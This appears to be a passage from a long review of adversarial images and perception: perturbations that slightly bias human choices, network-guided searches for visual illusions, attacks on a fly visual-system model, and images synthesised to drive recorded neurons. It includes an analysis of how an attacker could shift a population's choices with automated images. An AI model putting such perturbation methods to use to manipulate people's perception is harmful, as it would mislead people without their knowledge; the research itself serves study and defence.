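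A perturbation might cause errors just by degrading the picture. To check for this, Elsayed and colleagues also tried turning each perturbation upside down before adding it to its photograph. The flipped version contains the same changes, but they no longer line up with the animal's ears or fur. Tests on two networks outside the ten confirmed that this was a good control. One of them correctly classified 99% of the clean pet photographs and 93% of those with flipped perturbations, but only 8.7% of those with upright ones.

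In another condition, neither button was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between dog and cat. The limit on the alteration was slightly larger, at 40 levels. Damage to the aeroplane gives participants no reason to prefer dog to cat, so a consistent preference for the target must come from the content of the perturbation.

People preferred the target at rates significantly above 50% for all three pairs. The preference was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

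When the correct answer was available, the upright perturbations also caused more errors than the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, whose team included all seven of the original authors, reanalysed the data in 2023 and estimated the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval). Most participants were tested on more than one pair of classes, giving 91 combinations of participant and class pair. By Elsayed's counts, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one in 61 of the 91.

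This was good evidence that some information had transferred from networks to people, though the effect on people was tiny compared with the effect on the networks. Veerabadran's team also saw a weakness in the flipped control. An upright perturbation might cover the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one covers less important features. When they repeated the cat and dog test with 50 online participants and no time limit, the error rate was still higher for the upright perturbations (13.5%) than for the control (8.9%). Some of the original effect may therefore have come from hiding useful features, although that can't explain why people chose "dog" for an aeroplane.

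The untimed result also complicates the original claim that these images fool people only when they have little time to look. Elsayed's team had invited readers to judge the pictures for themselves, and had surveyed 13 people by email about one spider image that participants often mistook for a snake when they saw it briefly. The team suggested two reasons people do better with more time. Feedback within the brain might make people truly more robust, or people might be just as vulnerable to a different kind of perturbation that can't be found using networks without feedback.

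It is less clear which parts of the method were necessary. Elsayed's team gave only one example, a photograph of a cat that already looked rather like a dog. The altered picture looked less like a dog when they used fewer networks or removed the blurring layer. But in 2023 the larger team found no reliably strong benefit from the blurring layer.

### Guessing the machine's label

Networks also give confident labels to patterns that look like nothing in particular. The creators of some of these patterns had called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone tested that description in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They showed people pictures that nobody had designed with human vision in mind, told them that a machine had looked at each one and sometimes gave surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer.

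The study had eight experiments, most with about 200 online participants. The first used 48 patterns produced by an evolutionary search to fool AlexNet, an early image classifier. Participants chose between the machine's label and a random label from another picture, and picked the machine's label 74% of the time. Other experiments offered the machine's second choice as the alternative, or all 48 labels at once. One asked "What is this?" instead of presenting the task as a guessing game. The rest used patterns that looked like television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces.

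Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance, and that share was at least 81% in every experiment. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed the data to calculate how often people matched the machine on average.

| Pictures and answers offered | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
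|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight static-like patterns | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
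| Photographs with an altered corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ so much because a participant can beat chance while disagreeing with the machine nearly all the time. With 48 trials and 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those who had exactly one. A random guesser has a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so this method would count $26 + 37/2 \approx 45\%$ of guessers as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half the trials.

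An average of 10% is still about five times chance, so the patterns did contain something that people could use. Dujmović and colleagues found that a minority of the patterns accounted for this result. One labelled "chainlink fence" looked like a chain-link fence. Others shared a colour or a curve with the object the machine had named, which let people rule out some of the alternatives. For 21 of the 48 patterns, people did no better than chance. On average, the machine's label was only the ninth or tenth most popular answer.

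A separate reanalysis on a blog, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, found that most people had called nearly every altered digit an 8. It also counted participants as above chance only if a confidence interval around their score excluded chance. By that standard, the share of participants above chance fell from 98% to 81% in the first experiment and from 81% to 8% for the static-like patterns. The second drop was partly because each person did only eight trials, so they had to match the machine on at least four to pass.

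### Changing the pictures and the alternatives

Dujmović's team then ran five experiments of their own. They began by showing participants ten of the evolved patterns, each with four labels to choose from. When the three wrong labels were drawn at random from the original set of 48, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. For another group, the researchers picked wrong labels that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, one pattern that the network classifies as a volcano contains a glowing orange curve, and the choices were volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, just above the 25% expected from guessing, although the network had assigned its own label more than 99% confidence with a thousand labels available.

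The choice of picture mattered just as much. Each of the same ten categories had five evolved patterns, and the researchers first asked 100 people which looked most and least like the category. New participants did far better than chance on the patterns judged most like their category, and significantly worse than chance on those judged least like it. The network was equally confident about both. If people and the network recognised a category by the same features, the patterns that fooled the network should all have worked about equally well on people.

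Patterns that meant nothing to people were also easy to find. Participants scored at chance on static-like patterns that fooled a network trained on handwritten digits. The researchers then made their own static to fool two networks trained on ImageNet, and showed people three such pictures at a time with real photographs of the target category. Participants chose none of the pictures significantly more often than chance.

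Their last experiment is the most relevant to using several guide models at once. They selected 20 pictures that ten networks classified confidently and almost unanimously. People chose the networks' label well above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives were chosen to resemble the picture. Two networks picked at random agreed on more than 90% of these pictures, while a network and a person agreed on only about 10%. Agreement among ten networks may therefore show only that the networks resemble one another.

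Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people and these networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. Their experiments show that a person can't recover the network's specific answer from most of these patterns. However, Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels by eye to be as tempting as possible, so the near-chance scores depend on the design as much as the high scores with random labels did. Agreement between people and networks varies with the pictures the experimenter uses and which other labels people can choose, so a better experiment wouldn't reveal a single value for it.

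Neither study showed that people had misperceived anything. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. Their participants judged resemblance, often while trying to predict a machine's answer. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous panda picture, even in a forced choice. That left open whether the small, noise-like perturbations that first made adversarial examples well known have any effect on people with unlimited viewing time.

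### Two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran's team removed the time limit and made the perturbations much smaller, capping them at 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph, of an omelette for example, side by side until they answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Because both versions showed the same omelette, participants couldn't choose by its obvious content, so even a very weak influence from the perturbation could be detected.

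The guide models were six accurate networks. Because participants used their own computers, the search also randomly rotated, resized and shifted the picture at each step and favoured perturbations that survived these changes. Each participant answered 96 real questions and 8 with obvious answers, included to catch people who weren't paying attention. About 390 people took part in each of three main experiments.

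In one experiment, both pictures showed the class named in the question. If the class was "cat", the search had altered one version of a cat to raise the networks' confidence that it was a cat, and the other to lower it. Participants chose the higher-confidence version 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance (95% interval, averaged over the four perturbation sizes). However, this could be simply because the search sharpened one cat and blurred the other.

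Another experiment avoided this problem by using a photograph of something else. One version had a perturbation towards the target and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right, so the two perturbations had the same size and statistics. The bias was 5 to 7 points. An additional test indicated that people were not treating distortion as a sign of the target, which was a possible explanation because the unflipped version looked more distorted to them.

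The last of the three was the most convincing. Participants saw two versions of the same picture, one perturbed towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards a class such as "truck". They were asked to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others. They tended to choose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about, again with a bias of 5 to 7 points. A general preference for sharper or more distorted pictures wouldn't explain this, because it would favour the same version under both questions. The weakness of this design is that asking which picture of an omelette is more cat-like is odd, and people may interpret the question differently.

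The bias grew with the size of the perturbation in all three experiments and was already reliable at 2 levels. In the cat and truck design, participants chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials at 2 levels. The average over all four sizes was 5 to 7 points above chance, so the three larger sizes must have averaged roughly 6 to 9 points. A network not used in the search made the predicted choice on 85.3% of trials at 2 levels.

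The same network only weakly predicted which pictures would work best on people. The correlation between its bias for a picture and the human bias was between 0.13 and 0.29, so an attacker who used it to pick the strongest pictures would gain only a modest advantage.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared two kinds of guide model, trained on the same data, to explore what people and networks might have in common. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the picture, somewhat like cells early in the visual system. Self-attention networks, first developed for language processing, can relate any part of a picture to any other and are based much less on biology. Perturbations from both kinds biased people's choices, with rates of 51.5% and 52.5%, but the difference wasn't reliable. When participants compared the two kinds of perturbation directly, at 16 levels, they reliably judged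 those from the self-attention networks to be more like the target.

These perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the picture in each pair whose perturbation had stronger edges. The researchers concluded that people and networks are sensitive to the same higher-order statistics of natural images, which are regularities in the arrangement of many pixels, such as how edges join into contours, rather than in overall brightness or contrast. The flipped control supports this, because flipping a perturbation preserves its contrast but breaks its alignment with the photograph. Resemblance to the brain's wiring is an unlikely explanation, because the less brain-like network works at least as well. But the experiments don't identify which statistics matter, and the correlation with edge strength was weak, at 0.16.

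### What a choice rate of 52% means

The 52% result is statistically solid. Assume that a quarter of each participant's 96 real trials used the smallest perturbation, which gives $389 \times 24 = 9{,}336$ choices. If the perturbation did nothing, about 4,668 of them would match the prediction, with a standard deviation of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{9{,}336} \approx 48.$$

A rate of 52% means about 4,855 matches, 187 more than expected. That gap is almost four standard deviations, and chance would produce one that large only about once in 10,000 repetitions of the experiment. Veerabadran's team used a different test, which compared participants rather than single choices, and reached much the same conclusion (p = 0.002).

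An attacker who wants one particular person to choose the "cat" version on one particular occasion has a 50% chance of success without any perturbation and a 52% chance with it. The same 52% rate would arise if the perturbation decided 4 choices in every 100 and the other 96 were coin tosses, because $4 + 96/2 = 52$, and the attacker couldn't tell in advance which 4 those would be. Testing whether one person is susceptible would also be slow, since it takes about 2,500 choices before a two-point bias equals two standard errors.

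Testing 100 times as many participants would give a far more precise estimate of the 52% average, but it wouldn't make the effect on each person any larger, and the attack on one person would still fail 48 times in 100.

An attacker who only needs to shift a total has better prospects. If a million people each made one such choice, the perturbation would add about 20,000 choices to the predicted side. To have a 95% chance of winning a majority, an attacker would need about 1,700 people if each had a 52% chance of choosing the predicted side, or about 190 if the chance were 56%. Veerabadran's team warn that an effect too weak to matter for any individual could be reliable across a population, and that a computer can produce the pictures automatically. These figures hold only if people have nothing else to base their choice on. The experiments were designed to keep a picture's obvious content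 from affecting the choice, but outside the laboratory that content usually determines what people call the picture.

The question that participants answered also limits what their choices can show. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) explain in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that neither picture looked anything like a cat and that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. When participants in the 2023 study named single altered pictures, they made few errors even at 16 levels. So even if everyone had always picked the predicted version, they would still have seen an omelette. The 2018 experiment came closer to deception, because people pressed "dog" for a picture of a cat. But that required a much larger perturbation and a glimpse of 63 milliseconds, and it added only a few errors per hundred trials.

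Stronger effects followed these early results, starting in 2023 with images that Gaziv and colleagues made using adversarially trained guide models.

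## Searching for new visual illusions with neural networks, from 2018

While these teams were altering photographs, others were trying to make neural networks produce new optical illusions. The error an illusion causes is easy to confirm by measurement, but a new effect is harder to find. The searches have produced many new pictures of known effects and no clear case of a new one.

### A small stock of examples

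Williams and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Optical Illusions Images Dataset*, tried to learn illusions from examples. They collected 6,725 images from two websites and picked out 500 with an obvious effect. They estimated that there are perhaps only a few dozen distinct kinds of illusion.

They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a network that generates images with one that learns to distinguish them from real examples, on a hand-picked subset. After seven hours of training, it had produced nothing of value. This was a quick trial with no tuning, so the failure alone is weak evidence. Williams and Yampolskiy's explanation matters more. They argued that a GAN trained on finished illusions gets no feedback about whether its own images deceive anyone. An artist can check a draft by looking at it, and natural selection favors butterfly eyespots that deceive other animals.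 They suggested having people give feedback during training, or building an accurate model of human vision and searching for images that deceive it.

Later collections of illusions remained small. *IllusionVQA* (2024) describes one with 16 original images edited into 100 variants, and another with 72 base images taken mostly from existing work. *IllusionVQA* itself uses pictures gathered from the internet, because programs that draw illusions produce only a few kinds.

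### Evolving patterns that seem to move

In the rotating snakes illusion, rings of black, blue, white and yellow segments seem to turn although the picture is still. *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a network called PredNet would reproduce this illusion. PredNet predicts the next frame of a video. Its design follows predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and passes on only the errors. The team trained it on about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps.

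They then gave the network 20 identical copies of a still picture, for which the correct prediction is another copy. A motion-tracking program compared the predicted frames. For the rotating snakes, the predicted frames turned in the direction that people report. They hardly moved for control pictures with the same colours in an order that looks still to people. The illusory rotation appeared only after about 400,000 training frames, ten times as many as the network needed to predict the rotation of a real propeller.

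The result varies between networks of the same design. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced it with a trained network that Watanabe's group had shared. They then trained ten more networks on the same film, changing only the random starting values, and found that only some reproduced the illusion. None of their networks predicted motion for a greyscale version of the snakes, even after training on greyscale film, though people see that version move. They concluded that predictive coding does not reliably produce human-like illusory motion.

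A learned model may not be necessary to explain the Rotating Snakes illusion. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, explain it with an array of standard motion detectors whose output levels off when the signal is strong. Their model has no free parameters and no training. It also predicts the weak reverse motion that people see at certain grey levels.

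In *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021) used PredNet to guide an evolutionary search. A program drew patterns, PredNet predicted the next frame for each, and the search kept and mutated the patterns with the best scores. The researchers fixed the layout in advance as concentric bands with alternating directions, much like the Rotating Snakes illusion.

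They could not simply score a pattern by how much motion PredNet predicted, because some patterns with large predicted motion looked still to people. By trial and error they arrived at

$$F = 0.7\,A + 0.3\,M,$$

where $A$ is high when the motion arrows across the picture are well aligned and $M$ is high when they are long and similar in length. Any pattern with fewer than 24 arrows scored zero. Some human knowledge of what makes a good illusion therefore entered the search through both the layout and the score. Sinapayen and Watanabe acknowledge that they can't justify most of the score's conditions from theory.

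At first the team had only informal reports that the patterns worked. In March 2025 they tested 293 people online with ten images. Two were known illusions by human designers, the rotating snakes and the Fraser-Wilcox illusion. Six were new patterns, and the team used the first images to score above 0.8 instead of picking the best-looking ones. The other two were a generated control with no predicted motion and a generated pattern that happened to match an existing illusion called "medaka".

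Participants rated the strength of any motion they saw, and the researchers divided each person's ratings by that person's highest. The median rating was 1 for the rotating snakes and 0.25 for the Fraser-Wilcox illusion. The two greyscale patterns that PredNet predicted would rotate scored between these, and most participants saw at least some motion in them. The colour patterns had a median of 0, although about a third of participants saw some motion in them. Nobody reported appreciable motion in the control.

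The search found patterns that make still pictures seem to move, but PredNet poorly predicted what people would see. It predicted expansion or contraction for four of the patterns, but most people who saw motion saw the predicted kind in only one of them. Its greyscale version also produced the better illusions, which is odd because greyscale training didn't help Kirubeswaran and Storrs's networks with the snakes. There was only one control image, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from PredNet's predictions and how much from the ring layout.

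The search also repeatedly arrived at patterns very similar to the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, which dates from 1979. This is evidence that the method can find real illusions but tends to find known ones. To look for new illusions elsewhere, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, ran predictive networks on 1,500 images, including ordinary photographs and paintings, and extracted patterns resembling motion illusions.

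### Identical squares that look different

A grey square looks darker on a white background than on a black one. In *Synthesizing Visual Illusions Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) wanted to find new backgrounds that produce this kind of effect. Several of these researchers had already found that networks trained on natural images shift the brightness and colour of such squares in the same direction as people do.

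Their guide model was a very small network, with one hidden layer of eight channels, trained to remove blur and noise from pictures. A generator drew a background, the program pasted two identical grey squares onto it, and the guide model processed the result. If $f_R$ and $f_L$ are the brightnesses that the guide model gives to the right and left squares, training the generator amounted to raising

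$$\alpha\,(f_R - f_L) + \beta\,B,$$

where $B$ measures how much the background resembles a chosen collection of textures or photographs, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The team also tried ODOG, a model that vision scientists had designed by hand to predict perceived brightness, in place of the network.

Ten observers judged 100 of these images, choosing the left square or the right square as lighter, or saying that they saw no difference.

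| Guide model | Saw the intended difference | Saw no difference | Saw the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small restoration network | 67.8% | 24.0% | 8.2% |
| ODOG | 71.2% | 21.6% | 7.2% |
| Both together | 69.5% | 22.8% | 7.7% |

When observers saw a difference, they agreed with the model's prediction about 90% of the time ($69.5/77.2$). The test used only backgrounds that a guide model had rated effective, so it had no baseline for how often an arbitrary texture makes two squares look different. But an arbitrary texture should not favour the predicted side, so this agreement is good evidence that the models' predictions transferred to people.

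This effect is far larger than the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues measured with their smallest perturbations, and it is a misperception in the strict sense because the squares are physically identical. But the attacker has much more freedom here, since the generator produces the entire background. The error is also modest, because people misjudge a shade of grey and don't mistake the square for another object.

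The background term $B$ was essential for producing varied images. When the researchers removed it and started from an untrained generator, every image became the same version of the textbook brightness illusion, with a light surround on one side and a dark surround on the other. This illusion, known since the nineteenth century, was the strongest brightness illusion the search could find in this model.

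### Pictures with two readings

Image generators have since made striking double pictures. A diffusion model, the usual type of image generator, starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text prompt. Communications of the ACM's *Fooling You, Fooling Me* describes how Andrew Owens and his colleagues combined the noise estimates for two prompts, so that one picture satisfies both. For a picture that changes when someone turns it upside down, each step can use

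$$\hat\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\epsilon(x, p_1) + R^{-1}\epsilon(Rx, p_2)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the unfinished picture, $\epsilon(x,p)$ is the model's estimate of the noise to remove so that $x$ fits the prompt $p$, $R$ turns the picture upside down, and $R^{-1}$ turns the estimate back. If $p_1$ is "a duck" and $p_2$ is "a rabbit", each step moves the picture towards a duck when upright and towards a rabbit when inverted. Replacing $R$ with a rearrangement of pieces gives a jigsaw with two solutions. For a picture that changes with viewing distance, the coarse part of the noise estimate can come from one prompt and the fine part from the other. The fine detail dominates close up but is too small to see from across a room.

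Someone who sees a rabbit when the picture is upside down isn't wrong, because the picture does depict a rabbit that way up. To make such a picture, the generator needs only a model of what pictures of ducks and rabbits look like, not a model of people's errors. *Do you see what I see?* (2025) used ChatGPT to make over 200 pictures that each show two animals, but describes generating optical illusions of any kind as very hard.

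Gomez-Villa and her colleagues later found that a diffusion model represents certain brightness and colour illusions much as people see them, and they used this to generate images that were again new examples of known effects. She told Communications of the ACM that the hard part is discovering the phenomenon, which would mean learning new rules of visual perception.

### How closely current models match people

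A guide model that lacks the known illusions is unlikely to be a reliable source of unknown ones. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten networks that estimate motion in film on the rotating snakes. They shifted the picture slightly between frames to imitate eye movements, which strengthen the illusion in people. Each network outputs an arrow at every point, and the team compared these arrows $P_i$ with the rotation $H_i$ that people report:

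$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i P_i \cdot H_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i |P_i|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i |H_i|^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the same directions everywhere, and $-1$ means the opposite directions. Most of the networks tracked a disc that really turned, but only Dual, a network modelled on the motion pathways of primates, partly reproduced the illusion. It predicted roughly the right rotation for greyscale and blue-yellow snakes, but often predicted the opposite rotation for red-green ones, which most people see turning in the same direction as the others.

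People can also train a network directly on human errors. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2021 study in which Kubota and colleagues trained networks on people's judgements of illusions. The networks gave answers close to people's and sometimes exaggerated the effect. The review also includes a modified version of a well-known illusion in which one arc really is longer than the other. GPT-4o and Qwen, two vision-language models (systems that answer questions about pictures in words), wrongly called it an illusion.

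This mistake suggests that such models may recognise a famous figure and repeat what people usually say about it. Eiji Watanabe, who led the 2018 PredNet study, designed a large test to distinguish such repetition from a response to the picture itself. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), he drew new versions of 25 illusions, versions with the misleading elements reversed, and controls without those elements. He collected 460,800 answers from two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without extended reasoning.

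The models rarely gave the illusory answer when he asked which line is longer, but they usually did when he told them that the lines were equal and asked which one looks longer. That wording encourages the models to pick a line, so he also checked whether their choice switched to the other line when he reversed the misleading elements.

| Model | Illusory answers, asked for the physical fact | Illusory answers, told the truth and asked how it looks | Followed the misleading elements when choosing a side | Illusions with an effect due to the picture |
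|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no reasoning | 13% | 71% | 55% | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, reasoning | 3% | 81% | 77% | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, no reasoning | 0.4% | 89% | 81% | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, reasoning | 0.6% | 87% | 85% | 16 of 25 |

A model whose choice of side didn't depend on the misleading elements would score 50% in the fourth column. Haiku without reasoning scores near that level, so most of its 71% has little to do with the picture. In the other three settings, the answers depend on the picture for about half the illusions or more. But all four settings also produced reports of illusions in controls that look normal to people. At least 90% of their answers about a Kanizsa figure with outward-facing corners described a triangle, and at least 92% of their answers about the control version of the rotating snakes described rotation.

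Watanabe took the expected human answers from earlier research rather than testing people. He also notes that the models may have learned only how people describe such figures. An attacker who optimised a picture against one of these models might therefore produce one that resembles a famous illusion but doesn't have its effect.

### Attacks on a model of the fly's visual system

Two 2026 studies used a model of the fruit fly's visual system to search for misleading stimuli. Lappalainen and colleagues built the model in 2024 from a wiring diagram of that system and trained it on film to estimate motion. It has about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections, but training adjusted only 734 parameters. Both studies tested their stimuli only on computer models, not on flies or people.

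Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, attacked the fly model's ability to detect a collision. They rendered objects flying towards the viewer and trained a small network to predict from the model's motion-detecting cells whether each object would hit or miss. They then optimised the surface pattern of an object on a collision course until this network predicted a miss. The pattern is fixed to the object, so it grows and shifts as the object approaches.

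The pattern's unfamiliarity didn't cause the model's error. The researchers looked for the nearest pattern that restored the correct answer, and found patterns that were equally far from the training examples but caused no error.

The cause was a simple measure of motion. Let $C_i$ be the brightness at a point near the centre of the visual field, relative to the average, and $C_j$ the brightness at its neighbour further out. The measure is

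$$g(\tau) = \big\langle C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t) - C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t)\big\rangle,$$

averaged over time $t$ and over all such pairs of neighbours. If a bright spot moves outwards from $i$ to $j$ in the delay $\tau$, the first product is positive, which signals an approaching object. If the spot turns from bright to dark on the way, $C_j(t)$ becomes negative and so does the product, which signals motion inwards. This is the reverse-phi illusion, in which a moving pattern that flips its contrast seems to move backwards. People, macaques and flies all experience it.

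The adversarial patterns also made $g$ negative, although their contrast never flipped. The team then optimised a pattern to lower $g$ without using the fly model. The predicted probability of a collision fell to about 0.3, but stayed above 0.8 when they raised $g$ instead. This links the adversarial pattern and reverse-phi motion, a known illusion, to the same weakness in one system. Real flies misjudge reverse-phi motion, so the adversarial pattern could plausibly fool them too, but an experiment with flies would have to confirm it.

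*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) used the same model to test how much such results depend on the particular trained copy. Lappalainen's team had released 50 copies with the same wiring but different trained values. Dhawan attacked ten of them, searching for the smallest perturbation that would reverse the direction of motion decoded from a drifting striped pattern. For stripe contrasts from 0.05 to 0.5, this took an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.21 to 0.27 times the contrast. At a contrast of 0.5, that is about 14% of the brightness range, far above the 1% in the crocodile test. Random noise of the same size never reversed the direction in 660 attempts. Adding stripes that moved the opposite way also reversed it, but required about twice the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

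These perturbations transferred unreliably, even between copies with identical wiring. At the smallest size that fooled the original copy, they fooled another fly model 15% of the time, compared with 29% between equally large ordinary convolutional networks. When all perturbations had the same size limit, the rates were 61% and 50%. Sharing a wiring diagram therefore gave no consistent advantage, and a living fly differs from the copies in more than their trained values.

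Reverse-phi isn't specific to the fly's wiring either, because the ordinary networks also reversed direction at some speeds. With narrow stripes, between 14 and 46 of the 50 fly models reversed direction, depending on the speed.

Dhawan also tried an illusion that needs no physical motion. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated gradients from dark to light, and this response depends on the same motion-detecting cells that the models simulate. He predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would report motion in the fly's turning direction and reverse it when he flipped the gradients. Only three did so for each orientation of the pattern, and none did so for both. Training may have taught the models to ignore such gradients, since a still picture contains no real motion, but he didn't test that explanation. These models would be of little use in searching for new still pictures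 that seem to move, even to flies.

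## Images designed to drive recorded neurons, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, several laboratories fitted models to the neurons of individual mice and monkeys, showed the resulting images to the same animals, and measured how the neurons fired instead of relying on an observer's report. Nobody had done this same-animal test with the fly models. Neurons are convenient to test because they give a graded response within a fifth of a second, whereas a person takes several seconds to make a single choice. Researchers can also fit a model to the same cells they will test, so the result depends less on transfer from another system.

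### Fitting a model to the cells under test

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, worked in V4, an intermediate stage of the primate pathway for recognising objects. They wanted to push chosen recording sites beyond the activity that natural pictures produce. A site is whatever one electrode picks up, which may be several neurons at once. An earlier account of the project, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, describes the procedure:

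1. Two macaques, each with a grid of 96 electrodes in V4, kept their eyes on a dot while pictures appeared for 100 milliseconds each. The 640 pictures showed rendered objects on unrelated backgrounds. The team kept 75 sites that responded reliably.
2. The researchers fitted a mapping from the internal activity of AlexNet, with its parameters fixed, to the firing rate of each site.
3. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient of the predicted firing rate for 700 steps.
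4. On later days they showed the resulting images to the same monkeys. They used 25 reference pictures, repeated every day, to check that each electrode was still recording the same activity.

The second step has to work with little data. The AlexNet layer they used has 384 features at each of 169 positions, or 64,896 numbers per picture, and they fitted the mapping on only half of the 640 pictures. They therefore used a variant of a method that separates where a site looks from what it responds to. In its basic form, the predicted response of site $i$ is

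$$\hat r_i(x) = \sum_{p,c} s_{ip}\,k_{ic}\,\phi_{pc}(x),$$

where $\phi_{pc}(x)$ is the activity of feature $c$ at position $p$, $s_{ip}$ is the weight of the position and $k_{ic}$ is the weight of the feature. This needs $169 + 384 = 553$ weights per site instead of 64,896.

The team had two goals. In the "stretch" condition they looked for the image with the highest $\hat r_i(x)$ and ignored every other site. In the "one-hot" condition they also tried to keep the others quiet:

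$$\max_x\; \hat r_i(x) \quad \text{while} \quad \hat r_j(x) \approx b_j \;\text{ for all } j \neq i,$$

where $b_j$ is the predicted response of site $j$ to random pixels. This is much harder, because most of the sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field.

In the 2018 results, 41 of 62 sites (66%) responded more strongly to at least one of five stretch images than to any of the 640 pictures. For the one-hot goal, the search found no usable image for 21 sites, and only 19 (31%) exceeded their highest response to the pictures. The non-target sites were generally quieter than with stretch images, but not silent. These figures are preliminary. The finished study added data from a third monkey, and its summary describes the independent control of whole populations as unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

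The natural maximum also comes from only 640 pictures, and a larger collection would probably have included pictures that drove the neurons more strongly. Still, the stretch images looked nothing like the pictures used to fit the model, so their success shows that its predictions held well outside its training data, as an attack would require.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, ran a similar loop in V1 of five mice. They recorded over 2,000 neurons per mouse with a microscope that detects neural activity as changes in fluorescence. They trained their own network on these recordings overnight, correcting for the mouse's eye movements and running. Its predictions reached 77.8% of the noise ceiling, the best score any model could get given how much the neurons' responses to the same image vary. For each of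 150 neurons per mouse, they then searched for the image that the network predicted would excite the neuron most. On a later day, they showed the mouse these images and recorded the same neurons' responses.

Inverting the learned model produced images with corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, rather than the small patch of blurred stripes that V1 neurons prefer according to the textbook view. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their optimised image than to the best striped patch, and 114 responded more strongly to it than to the best matching piece of 5,000 new photographs. The team had chosen neurons that responded reliably and whose responses the models predicted reasonably well, so the success rate for all V1 neurons could be lower.

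Researchers have since used the method to find image changes that barely affect a neuron's response, as well as the images it responds to most. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes an experiment with images that differ from a neuron's optimal image but should excite it about as much. Control images were closer to the optimal image in pixels but produced only 55% as much activity. As in the earlier work on image quality, the direction of a change mattered more than its size.

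### Letting the neuron guide the search

It is also possible to search without an encoding model. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, showed monkeys computer-generated images, measured the response of a neuron in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and used those responses to choose the next images. If $r$ is the measured firing rate and $G$ is a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image, the search looks for

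$$z^* = \arg\max_z\; r\big(G(z)\big).$$

The researchers could not compute a gradient through a living brain, so they used an evolutionary search that kept and recombined the lists that produced the most firing.

The generator makes this search feasible because its input has far fewer numbers than an image has pixels, and nearly every input produces an image with contours, colours and textures. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that the generator's makers trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activity of a late layer in an image classifier. So the search relies on what a network has learned about photographs, even though it needs no model of the neuron.

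The evolved images excited neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. The more closely a new picture resembled a neuron's evolved image, the more strongly that neuron tended to respond to it. Testing the search method thoroughly on neurons would have taken too much recording time, so Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested it on the units of artificial networks.

The methods require the animal at different stages. The times below are calculated from the published presentation rates and exclude set-up and interrupted trials. The times for evolved images use the timing in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), which extends the method to two generators and three visual areas.

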